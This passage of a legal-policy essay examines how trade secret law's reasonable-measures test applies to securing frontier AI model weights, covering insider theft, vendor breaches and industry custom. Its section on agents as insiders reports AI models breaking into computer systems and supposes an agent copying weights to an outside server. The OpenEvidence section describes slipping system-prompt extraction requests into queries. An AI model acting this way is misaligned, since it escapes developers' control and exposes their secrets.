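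Electro-Craft's physical security was poor. Its main plant had seven unlocked entrances, and staff threw old drawings away without destroying them. But the court was more troubled by the company's failure to tell people what was secret. Electro-Craft did not mark its technical documents confidential, let employees see them freely, sent drawings to customers and suppliers without special markings, and held open days where the public could watch its manufacturing. Some employees had signed confidentiality agreements, but that was not enough. People in the industry often moved between competitors, and a motor's dimensions are not obviously secret in the way a hidden formula is, so the company needed to tell employees clearly what it considered secret.

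In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit considered whether a boat builder had made reasonable efforts to protect its customer information. Yellowfin kept the information on a password-protected system and limited which employees could see it. But it encouraged Kevin Barker, a vice president, to keep customer information on his own phone and laptop, and it continued to employ him after he refused to sign an agreement that would have bound him to confidentiality. It did not tell him to secure the information on his devices, or ask him to delete it when he left to start a rival company. The court concluded that no reasonable jury could find Yellowfin's efforts adequate. The password did little to protect the information once Yellowfin had let it leave the system without any control over what Barker did with it.

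In *Snyder v. Beam Technologies*, a 2025 Tenth Circuit decision, the usual roles were reversed, and a former employee accused his former employer of misusing information he claimed as a trade secret. Snyder lost because he had shared the information, which consisted of lists of insurance brokers, with Beam without confidentiality restrictions. Getting a promise of confidentiality first would have taken him almost no effort or money.

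In all three cases, the owner had omitted a basic precaution, and a frontier developer would be unlikely to repeat the mistake. Anyone who works with unreleased weights knows they are secret, even if the file isn't marked. Developers can also make every employee sign an agreement and forbid them to keep weights on personal laptops. A company could do all that and still let one engineer copy the complete file without a second person's approval, and its lawyers would have little reason, based on these decisions, to tell it to stop.

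Yellowfin is the most useful comparison with Google. In both cases, an insider ended up with company files outside the company's control. Yellowfin had encouraged Barker to keep information on his own devices, whereas Google had forbidden what Ding did, and he had signed agreements not to do it. The law rightly treats this as a large difference, because Ding knew he was breaking his promise, but the ban and the agreements did not make the files any harder to remove.

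### The weight courts give to agreements

Almeling and his co-authors also found that, in the federal cases, confidentiality agreements with employees and business partners were the precautions most associated with courts finding that an owner had taken reasonable measures. This is a correlation, and companies that get everyone to sign may also be more careful in other ways. The study also covered decisions only up to 2008, when fewer secrets were in cloud storage. But the finding fits the later cases well. Google had agreements, while Yellowfin kept an executive who refused to sign one.

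Courts have good reasons to value agreements. A signature is evidence that the employee knew the information was secret, and it creates the duty that a thief breaches. Neither helps much with an employee who has already decided to steal. Someone planning security for weights would begin with that employee and ask how far they could get. The measures in the Ding case look thinner beside RAND's recommendations for SL3:

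| | Google's measures in the Ding case | RAND's advice for weights at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff with related duties, according to prosecutors; over 160,000 people for many files, according to the defence | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights |
| Making a copy | One engineer managed it alone on a work laptop | Several people, including a senior executive, approve any complete copy |
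| Transfers out | Monitoring of certain transfers, with logs for later review | Interfaces that limit how much data users can take out |
| Staff | Confidentiality agreements and security training | Background checks, new screening every six months for people with access, and training in reporting suspicious behaviour |
| Testing | No simulated attack mentioned in the indictment | An outside team attacks the system with an employee's login details |

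The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which may have guarded its weights much more closely than the files Ding took, since many engineers need chip documentation but few need to copy weights. Under Posner's balancing, a court could also expect more protection for weights than for chip documentation. But none of these decisions required measures close to those in the right-hand column, and a developer would learn more from them about employment contracts than about approvals for copying.

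The row on staff includes training in reporting suspicious behaviour, which might have helped in the Ding case. Ding had asked a former intern to scan his badge while he was away. The scans took place on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, when Google was already looking into the 66 files. A well-trained employee might have told the security team about such a strange request, and Fuller would then have had a reason to doubt Ding's answers before closing the case.

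### Liability and good security

The best defence of these decisions is that the court in a trade secret case is deciding whether the person who took the information should be liable to its owner, not whether the owner's security was good. Ding lied to an investigator and hid his second career. Acquitting him because Google labelled its documents badly would have benefited a dishonest employee without immediately making anyone's files safer. A court can sensibly require only enough precaution to show that the owner treated the information as secret and that the thief knew it.

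The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* similarly argues that the August ruling neither vindicated Ding nor exonerated Google's "security posture". So the convictions don't prove that Google's measures were good, or that they are good enough for weights under American law.

Supporters of a flexible standard can argue that the reasonable measures test has seemed undemanding mainly because courts were usually comparing the company with someone who had behaved worse. If Congress made reasonable measures a public duty, the developer would be the defendant. A regulator would hear the same evidence about the notes application, the closed investigation and the 19 months, but would have no thief to compare with the company. It could ask whether searching Ding's logs on 8 December would have been worth the effort, and the answer would almost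 certainly be yes.

That reply is convincing about what a regulator could do, but less convincing about what would happen if legislators simply copied "reasonable measures" into a new law. American courts generally assume that a legislature reusing an established legal term intends its established meaning. A developer's lawyers would cite decades of trade secret cases in which agreements, passwords and restricted access were enough. Some judges would follow those cases, and others might see that the new law had a different purpose. Legislators could avoid much of the argument by stating that measures must be reasonable in light of the harm a stolen model could do, and that success in a trade secret case does not prove compliance.

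Even then, a regulator would need to judge the security before a theft. It is easy to see afterwards that Fuller should have searched the logs. An inspector visiting Google in November 2023 would have found a monitoring system, trained staff and thousands of signed agreements, and might well have approved. To discover the weakness, the inspector would have needed to try removing confidential files from an ordinary employee's laptop, a test close to the simulated attack that RAND recommends.

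### AI agents as insiders

A software agent that writes code or runs experiments for a developer may have access to the same systems as the engineer it assists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into computer systems at another company and at OpenAI itself. After those break-ins, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that an agent's misuse of its access was the kind of unpredictable spying that Judge Goldberg excused DuPont from guarding against.

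Lawyers have begun to adjust their advice. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Nealon recommends that companies updating their trade secret protections examine their agents' permissions and the technical limits on them. He also says the courts' guidance on liability when agents go rogue is uncertain.

Confidentiality agreements are the precaution that has mattered most in court, but an AI agent cannot make a legally binding one, and the threat of prison does not reliably deter it. Written instructions to keep files secret may influence what the agent does, but they create no duty that the company could enforce against it. Background checks and exit interviews have no obvious equivalent for agents. The company is left with technical controls on what the agent can read and where it can send data, and technical controls were the part of Google's security that failed against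 Ding.

Companies may also have less time to notice a theft by an AI agent. Ding copied documents into his notes over many months, which gave Google's analysts plenty of chances to notice. An agent with the same access could probably copy them much faster, and a company may run many agents at once. Reviewing the logs after a tip would then be too late, even if the tip arrived the next day. To protect weights, the developer would need controls that block an unusual transfer while it is happening.

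In principle, a flexible standard can adapt to all of this, because a court can find a company's precautions unreasonable once everyone in the industry knows about the danger. But courts can do that only when somebody brings a case. If an outsider tricks an agent into sending out the weights, the developer can sue the outsider, and the defence will probably ask why the agent had access to them. If the agent copies the weights to an outside server without anyone's direction, there may be nobody to sue, because trade secret law applies to people and organisations, not software. No court would then have a reason to examine the developer's precautions unless someone later obtained the copy and used it.

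## Who answers when a contractor or vendor leaks

Frontier developers rely on outside companies to test their models, supply training data and provide the computers that run the models. Both leaks of model weights that RAND counted came through outsiders who had received the file from the developer. If an outsider leaks a secret, the owner may have to show a court that sharing it was reasonable, which usually depends on what the outsider had promised.

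### Monsanto's pesticide data

An owner can share a secret and keep its legal protection if the people who receive it owe a duty of confidence. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information" loses the property right in it.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The company kept the data under strict security. A 1978 law then allowed the agency to publish much of the data and use it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation.

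The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, companies could mark material as a trade secret, and the statute guaranteed that the agency would not publish it. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Before 1972, the statute gave no such guarantee. Officials who leaked secrets without authority committed a crime, but the Court held that this did not guarantee confidentiality. After September 1978, companies knew from the statute what the agency could do with their data, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the statute provided.

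The case was about compensation rather than reasonable measures, but it matters for bills that would give the government access to unreleased models. If the NSA received a copy of the weights under the proposed American AI Security Act, developers would be wise to ask for an express promise of confidentiality in the statute.

### Turret Labs and the borrowed gatekeeper

In the Second Circuit's *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the owner of a secret had let a business partner decide who could see it. Turret Labs made Dock EnRoll, a program for scheduling air cargo shipments and paying the fees, and gave Lufthansa's American cargo business an exclusive licence and the right to approve users. Turret Labs alleged that CargoSprint got in by posing to Lufthansa as a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges shipping for others, and then built a copy of the program.

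Turret Labs listed many precautions, including keeping its servers in monitored cages in a restricted data centre and requiring users to log in with a username and password that Lufthansa had approved. The court still upheld the dismissal of its claim because Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any user had promised to keep the program confidential, or that Lufthansa had to limit access to people who had made that promise. The court called the caged servers "largely irrelevant" because Lufthansa could let someone log in and look at the program.

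That remark would not apply to weights. Turret Labs' secret was mainly how its program worked, which every user could see. A customer can use an AI model for years without seeing the numbers in its weight file, and a locked server protects them. The decision is also a summary order, which does not bind later courts.

### Two contracts in the First Circuit

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Massachusetts, has since decided two cases that depended largely on what a contract required. Judge Thompson's opinion in *Allstate Insurance Company v. Fougere* (2023) concerned two insurance agents who ran their own offices but sold only Allstate's policies. After Allstate ended their contracts, they kept spreadsheets listing thousands of its customers, with the renewal dates and premiums that a rival would need to undercut Allstate.

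The agents argued that Allstate had protected the information badly by failing to control how their offices handled customer data or make sure that none remained on their computers afterwards. The court disagreed. Thompson wrote that the test was "reasonableness, not perfection". The contracts identified what was confidential and required the agents to return it, and Allstate had used passwords, given access only to agents and ended their access when they left.

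In *Analog Technologies, Inc. v. Analog Devices, Inc.* (2024), the court held, in an opinion by Judge Lynch, that Analog Devices had not misappropriated Analog Technologies' confidential chip designs because it no longer had a duty to keep them secret. Analog Technologies had shared the designs under an agreement made in 2000, and the duty of confidentiality expired in 2011. A second agreement, in 2015, released Analog Devices from any claims under the first and imposed no duty of secrecy that would continue after it ended. Analog Devices ended that agreement in 2021 and kept using the designs.

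Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, presents both decisions as guidance on reasonable measures. That is right about *Allstate* but a stretch for *Analog*, because the *Analog* court did not decide whether the designs were trade secrets. *Analog* is more useful as a warning about when a vendor's duty of confidentiality ends. If a developer gives a vendor a copy of its weights, that duty should last as long as the vendor has the copy.

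### OpenEvidence's chatbot

A court in Massachusetts nearly ruled on an AI company's precautions. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025, it sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. OpenEvidence accused them of trying to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions for how it should behave, by slipping requests for the prompt into medical questions.

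OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) lists several precautions. The company encrypted its code, trained the model to refuse requests for its system prompt and banned such requests in its terms of use. Employees and consultants signed confidentiality agreements, and only the few employees who worked on the system prompt could read it.

Its check on users was much weaker. Members of the public could ask two questions a week, but healthcare providers had unlimited access. To register as a provider, a user entered some personal details and a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number assigned by the US government. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie entered the number of a medical professional in Florida. The Chambers overview predicts that when a company relies on a credential so easy to obtain, defendants will argue that the door was "effectively unlocked".

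Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued in reply that the case rested on a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot had declined to answer. It added that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no American number to enter, and that OpenEvidence's own engineering lead had posed as a doctor to test Pathway's product. If this account of the chat is accurate, the model's training worked after the user check had failed, which is a good argument for having more than one barrier.

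The suit ended without a ruling on any of this. OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025 after Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*). About a week later, it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*). OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

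### How much the vendor's own security matters

In the four decided cases, the outcome followed the promise of secrecy closely:

| Case | Outsider | Promise of secrecy | Result for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monsanto* | Federal agency | Only for data submitted from 1972 to 1978 | Possible compensation for that data only |
| *Turret Labs* | Licensee and its users | None alleged | Lost |
| *Allstate* | Agents with their own offices | Still in force | Won |
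| *Analog* | Licensee | Expired or released | Lost |

None of these courts required the owner to show that the outsider's computers were secure. *Allstate* is the clearest example, because the agents pointed to how their own offices handled data and the court was not persuaded. Judge Posner was similarly lenient with Rockwell when machine shops kept its drawings after promising to return them.

Courts look at security measures as well as promises. Electro-Craft lost although some of its employees had signed agreements, and the insurer in *Mortensen* lost over its paper files. Even in *Turret Labs*, the Second Circuit faulted the owner for not explaining how its security would have stopped an intruder who already had a login. It also cited a Ninth Circuit decision, *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings*, which counted both the encryption of the source code and customers' promises of confidentiality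 in the owner's favour.

So courts do consider technical measures, but in these cases they looked at the owner's measures. None of the decisions depended on whether a vendor that had promised secrecy had also defended its network well. This may be because the outsider was the defendant in most of these disputes, and it would be odd to let Allstate's former agents keep its customer lists because their own offices had been careless. A court might rule differently if the owner had been careful but hackers broke into a vendor with poor security, though hackers seldom appear in court to raise the vendor's carelessness as a defense.

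### The Mercor breach

Two incidents in the spring of 2026 involved outside companies that worked for frontier developers. Neither is reported to have exposed model weights.

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attack on it began with other companies' software. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised a security scanner, which gave it the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. According to the article, the group published two versions of LiteLLM on 27 March that contained code to collect passwords and access keys. Those versions were online for about 40 minutes.

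Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web reported that, according to court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents.

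The developers were more worried that the files might reveal how they select data and train their models. It was unclear in early April whether the hackers had obtained any of this information. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going.

A company that supplies training data has little need for model weights, but the size of the theft Lapsus$ claimed is worrying. If the claim is true, Lapsus$ took about as much data from one supplier as a weight file might contain. A weight file's large size protects it only if someone limits or monitors outgoing traffic.

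Signed confidentiality terms would probably have preserved a developer's legal rights in any training methods it had shared with Mercor, at least until the hackers spread those methods widely. The terms could not have stopped malicious code from collecting passwords. Mercor would probably not be liable for misappropriation, because it was the victim of a theft and did not choose to disclose or use anyone's secrets, but it would owe the developers whatever security it had promised them by contract. The people who maintained LiteLLM had never received the developers' secrets, so nobody would have thought to ask them for a confidentiality agreement.

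On 1 April, a woman in Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor over the personal data of more than 40,000 people. She alleged that Mercor had inadequate security and had relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it properly. The vendor's own security is the main issue in that lawsuit, which is rarely true of trade secret cases.

### A contractor's login to Claude Mythos Preview

Some information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could find flaws in their own systems. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

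SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) recounts Bloomberg's 21 April report. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used that person's login, and details from the Mercor breach helped it find the model. Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for hacking, and could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

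Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The group could send questions to the model and read the answers, but there is no report that it copied the weights.

Confidentiality terms might have satisfied a court here. If the contractor and its staff had promised to keep their access private, Anthropic's position would be much like Allstate's. The other forum members had presumably signed nothing, but trade secret law covers people who use a secret they have reason to know reached them through a breach of duty. Anthropic might have had more trouble showing that these members had obtained a secret at all, since they saw only what any authorised user of the model would see.

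The terms would have failed as a security measure on the first day. They could forbid the contractor's employee to share the login, but a login that worked only from the employee's own computer would have been much harder to share. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". That is a fair description of a password that works for anyone who has it, but it is too broad because some access controls are built into hardware.

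David Lindner, the security chief at another company, thought that thousands of people probably had authorised access to Mythos and that this made a leak nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez). A developer could not accept the same risk of a leak with the weight file.

### Rules for suppliers

A prescriptive law could require any company that holds weights to use the same controls as the developer and to demand them from its own suppliers. Lawyers call this a flow-down requirement. Section 1513 would do something similar for contractors that store or host AI for the Pentagon.

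The law could also bind the supplier directly. An official could then inspect the supplier without waiting for the developer to complain, and the supplier would remain bound even if the developer's lawyers forgot a clause or let it expire, as happened to Analog Technologies.

A rule requiring companies to wait a day before installing any new version of outside software might have kept the poisoned library out of Mercor's systems, because the two poisoned versions were online for 40 minutes. Companies following this rule could still meet the two-day deadline that RAND suggests for critical security updates on staff devices. But a rule requiring companies to install every update immediately would have made the attack worse.

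The obvious objection is cost, because developers use many small suppliers and most could not afford background checks, isolated networks and expert teams to test their defenses with simulated attacks. Some would stop working for AI companies, leaving developers dependent on fewer suppliers. A breach at any one of them could expose several competitors' secrets at once, as people already feared with Mercor.

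Supporters of such rules can reply that weights, unlike Rockwell's drawings, need never leave the owner's systems. A machine shop needs the drawing to make a part, but a contractor can evaluate a model by sending it questions. The strict controls would apply only to the few suppliers that hold the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 200 suppliers, four of which hold weights, and that the controls cost $500,000 a year per supplier. Applying them to all 200 would cost $100 million a year, but applying them to only those four would cost $2 million.

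This is a good answer for evaluators and most other contractors, and it gives developers a reason to stop handing out copies. But it would leave companies like Mercor outside the strictest rules, so developers would still have to protect their training methods mainly through contracts and by sharing less.

### Weights on a cloud company's servers

The reply does not work for cloud companies. Leading developers rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and sell access to their models through the same companies' cloud services, so the weights sit on hardware the developers do not own. The developer may control the accounts and encryption keys, but the cloud company employs the guards and the technicians who repair the machines.

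Employees of contractors and vendors are insiders too, even though the developer did not hire them and may not know their names. A developer that rents servers has to rely on the cloud company to catch an engineer like Linwei Ding.

A law could ban developers from keeping weights on rented hardware, but very few companies could afford enough data centres of their own. The weights might also be no safer there, since a large cloud company probably has more experience with physical security than a young AI developer.

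A developer that encrypted its weights and had a major cloud company promise confidentiality would probably meet the reasonable measures test. If a technician then stole the file, the developer could sue the technician. But if foreign spies stole it because the cloud company had failed to fix a security flaw, trade secret law would offer the developer little recourse against the company, since the company had neither used the secret nor chosen to disclose it. The developer would have to rely on its contract, and cloud contracts commonly limit how much the provider must pay. People harmed through use of the stolen model could not normally enforce that contract.

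Confidential computing could reduce the developer's need to trust the cloud company by keeping the weights unreadable to its staff. But the 2024 versions were weak against physical attacks, and the cloud company holds the chips, so the developer would still have to trust anyone with physical access to them.

Direct rules therefore make more sense for cloud companies than for most suppliers. There are few cloud companies, they can afford the controls, and the largest already run separate facilities for classified government work. A developer also cannot install its own cap on outgoing data in another company's building or screen that company's technicians. The EU's AI Act requires a model's provider to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, but a provider that rents its servers must rely on contracts for much of that.

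A law that covered both the developer and its cloud company would need to say which of them must carry out each control. The developer could approve every copy of the weights and hold the encryption keys, while the cloud company screened its technicians and limited outgoing traffic. If the law didn't assign these duties, each company might assume the other was watching for large transfers.

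## Whether industry custom sets the bar

A developer accused of guarding its weights badly will probably answer that its competitors take similar precautions. In a trade secret case, this kind of industry custom can be evidence of which precautions are normal, or evidence that someone who received information knew it was confidential. The first use matters far more for weights, because nobody who works with an unreleased model could doubt that the file is secret.

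### PlayWood's noisy track

In February 1993, the two brothers-in-law who ran PlayWood Toys met representatives of Learning Curve, which sold Thomas the Tank Engine trains, to discuss making toys for the company. According to PlayWood, both sides orally agreed to keep the conversation confidential. Learning Curve's trains sold well, but its track did not because it was almost identical to a rival's. Robert Clausi, PlayWood's designer, suggested cutting grooves into the wood so that the track would look more realistic and clack under a train. A woodworker made a sample during the meeting, and Learning Curve's designer took it away. PlayWood did not ask for a receipt or a written agreement.

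In December 1994, Clausi's brother-in-law found Learning Curve's new "Clickety-Clack Track" in a shop. A jury decided that Learning Curve had misappropriated a trade secret, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, ruling in part that PlayWood had failed to guard its idea. In *Learning Curve Toys v. PlayWood Toys* (2003), the Seventh Circuit reinstated the verdict. Judge Ripple accepted that PlayWood could have done more, but held that the jury was entitled to find the company's reliance on a spoken promise reasonable.

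The court did not find a custom of secrecy among toy companies. Ripple relied on testimony about the spoken agreement and on Learning Curve's having shared its own costs and unreleased designs at the same meeting. Several of Learning Curve's former business associates also testified that it routinely made such agreements, but their testimony covered only that company's practice. Ripple added that the jury could consider "the relevant industry" along with the size and sophistication of the two companies, but he did not say what toy companies normally do to keep secrets. An expert described the industry's standard practice for licensing prototypes, and the court used his evidence to decide what the idea was worth.

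An inventor relied on custom more directly in *Nadel v. Play-By-Play Toys* (Second Circuit, 2000). He alleged that the company had used his idea for a spinning, noisy plush toy without paying him, contrary to industry custom. That custom concerned what a company owes an inventor who shows it an idea, not how carefully the inventor must protect the idea.

### Custom as a measure of precautions

The best-known trade secret decisions rarely compare an owner's security with that of its competitors. Under Judge Posner's test in *Rockwell*, courts weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution, and custom has no separate role. Courts do sometimes consider the conditions of a trade, which can help or hurt the owner. In *Electro-Craft*, employees often moved between competitors, which was a reason to expect clearer warnings about what was secret. In *Learning Curve*, the industry was one reason for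 demanding less of a two-man company. Neither decision rested on a comparison with rivals' precautions.

A good argument for letting custom set the bar is that it helps with the problem of fair notice, because a company can find out roughly what its competitors do. A court would also need little expertise to apply the standard. If every other developer requires a second person to approve a copy of the weights, a court can easily see that a company without that control has fallen behind.

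The argument is weaker when the whole industry has poor security. A trade secret court might well excuse a developer that was no worse than its rivals, particularly if ruling against it would let a thief keep the stolen weights. Courts have been less willing to excuse companies whose carelessness destroyed someone else's property.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them the next day off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow.

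The weather bureau had broadcast two forecasts on 8 March, one in the morning and a more worrying one at ten that evening. Four other tows, influenced by the morning forecast, had sheltered behind the breakwater. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radio sets, but these did not work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (Southern District of New York, 1931), the cargo owners argued that a tug without a radio able to receive the forecasts was unseaworthy, and the trial judge agreed.

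In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit upheld that decision. He acknowledged that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A trade could not set its own test, and the courts had the final say on what care required.

Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so Hand found that there was no custom at all. He therefore did not have to condemn something that everybody did, and it was enough that some had thought radios necessary. He also had unusually good evidence that they were right. A suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, and tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges could not easily escape a storm once it arrived. Masters of two of the sheltering tows testified about why they had stopped, and the master of the *Montrose* said he would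 have done the same if he had received a report like the evening one.

The court formally applied maritime law and called the tugs "unseaworthy". But Hand reasoned about reasonable prudence, and lawyers treat the decision as a leading authority on negligence, the law requiring people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The coal's owners could not install a radio on someone else's tug, whereas a trade secret owner with poor security risks only its own claim. If a court applied Hand's reasoning to trade secrets, a developer that followed its industry's lax practices would lose its case against the thief. The reasoning makes more sense as part of a public duty to secure weights.

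### Hand's test applied to weights

Under a duty modelled on *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its security matched its competitors'. A regulator could look for an effective precaution that some companies already used and that cost little compared with the danger.

Requiring a colleague's approval for access is a strong candidate. Anthropic's early post *Frontier Model Security* describes a system in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic wrote that major technology companies already used this design widely and that even young AI companies without large resources could adopt it. A developer that still let one engineer copy the weights alone would resemble the owner of the *Hooper*. Confidential computing would have been a poor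 candidate in 2024, when it was still immature.

Hand's opinion also limits how far a developer could rely on complying with a rule written for another purpose. A federal statute covered radio transmitters on ships, but Hand thought it irrelevant because transmitters are used to call for help, not to receive weather forecasts. By the same reasoning, passing every required test of a model's hacking abilities would not defend a developer against a complaint that it stored the weights carelessly.

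Proof would be harder to obtain than it was in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. Masters of competing tows could explain their decisions in open court, but a rival lab's head of security would be reluctant to describe how the lab guards its weights. The regulator would also have to show that the missing control would probably have stopped the theft. This would be harder than showing that radio forecasts would have kept the tugs in harbour, because a thief blocked by one control may find another way in.

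### What frontier developers promise

Most leading developers now publish a policy explaining how they will manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists weight security among their shared features. Developers therefore customarily write about weight security, but their promises differ considerably.

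*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison. The table uses its account of the policies in force in late 2025, but the Anthropic entry also draws on the company's later policy.

| Developer | What its security should achieve | Insiders | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
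| Anthropic | Stop most criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states using untargeted methods | Ordinary employees covered, sophisticated or state-compromised ones excluded | Roughly yearly review of procedures, with wider review of some risk reports |
| OpenAI | No stated threshold for sufficient security | No stated threshold | Independent security audits for models with "High" capability |
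| Google DeepMind | RAND's security levels, matched to the model's abilities | Covered wherever the level is SL3 or above | No substantial process for confirming that security is sufficient |
| Meta | Tighter limits on access as models become more capable | Only "a small number of experts" have access at the top level | No substantial process |
| xAI | "Appropriate information security standards", without detail on the measures | No detail on the measures | No substantial process |
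| DeepSeek | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy |

DeepSeek had not joined the 2024 Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to publish such policies. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, had joined but had not published one. DeepSeek also lets anyone download the weights of its main models, so those weights are no longer secret once released. A court would therefore learn little about how to guard weights that a company wants to keep secret by counting DeepSeek as part of the industry custom.

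Anthropic's description of its attackers comes from its ASL-3 security standard. In May 2025, the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those under pressure from a state. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because it was mainly worried that many people would get an unguarded model that could help them make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that worked on the public product than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much.

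That argument is reasonable about amateurs who want to make a weapon, but much less convincing about a foreign government, which needs only one copy and might recruit one of those few employees. If a court treated the exclusion as evidence of custom, it could conclude that a respected developer had considered the risk of a planted engineer and decided not to defend against it.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it promises to do alone. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at SL4 and controls on every insider, including the chief executive. For itself, it plans to fund ambitious security research and to log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. These would be substantial improvements, but the company does not guarantee that they will reach the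 level it recommends.

### Security scores

Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

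Scores for describing security measures ranged from 0 to 74 per cent, the widest spread among the criteria for reducing risk:

| Company | Score for security measures |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |
| Naver | 0% |

Amazon did best because it described its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards it used. A separate criterion was whether companies had stated how secure their models needed to be. Meta scored 75 per cent on that and OpenAI 10 per cent, almost the reverse of their positions in the table. Meta had described the security it needed but few of the measures for achieving it. OpenAI had listed measures for one level of capability without defining what would be sufficient.

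Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on independent confirmation that security was good enough, at 25 per cent each. A company that only matched its competitors could therefore leave its security largely unchecked by outsiders.

The scores measure companies' written policies, not their security. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes, or promise more than it does. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had led people to expect. Other assessments produce different rankings because they count more than written policies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind overall, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the policy of one company it assessed, the Emirati firm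 G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

The results show that the bar depends heavily on how a court defines custom. Across all 65 criteria, the median company scored 18 per cent, but a company that copied the best existing promise on each would have scored 54 per cent. A court that measured a developer against the typical company would require something near the lower figure. A court that followed Hand would require something closer to the higher one, because he sided with those who had thought the device necessary. But he was judging equipment that worked, and a written promise is weaker evidence that a measure is practical.

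Industry custom also depends on which companies count as part of the industry. Amazon and Microsoft scored highest for security measures, and both run large cloud businesses that have protected other companies' data for years. A developer that rented its servers from one of them would have a weak argument that the two companies are in a different business.

### Custom in a race

A small group of competitors can settle on weak security even if each would prefer everyone to do better, because a company falls behind its rivals if it alone adopts a control that delays research by a month. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, writing that if one company paused to improve safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

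Anthropic used this reasoning to justify making some of its promises conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research centre, explains that the old policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Concern about falling behind is a poor reason for a court to accept the resulting security as reasonable, even though the concern is understandable. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others as proof that it had met the industry's standard.

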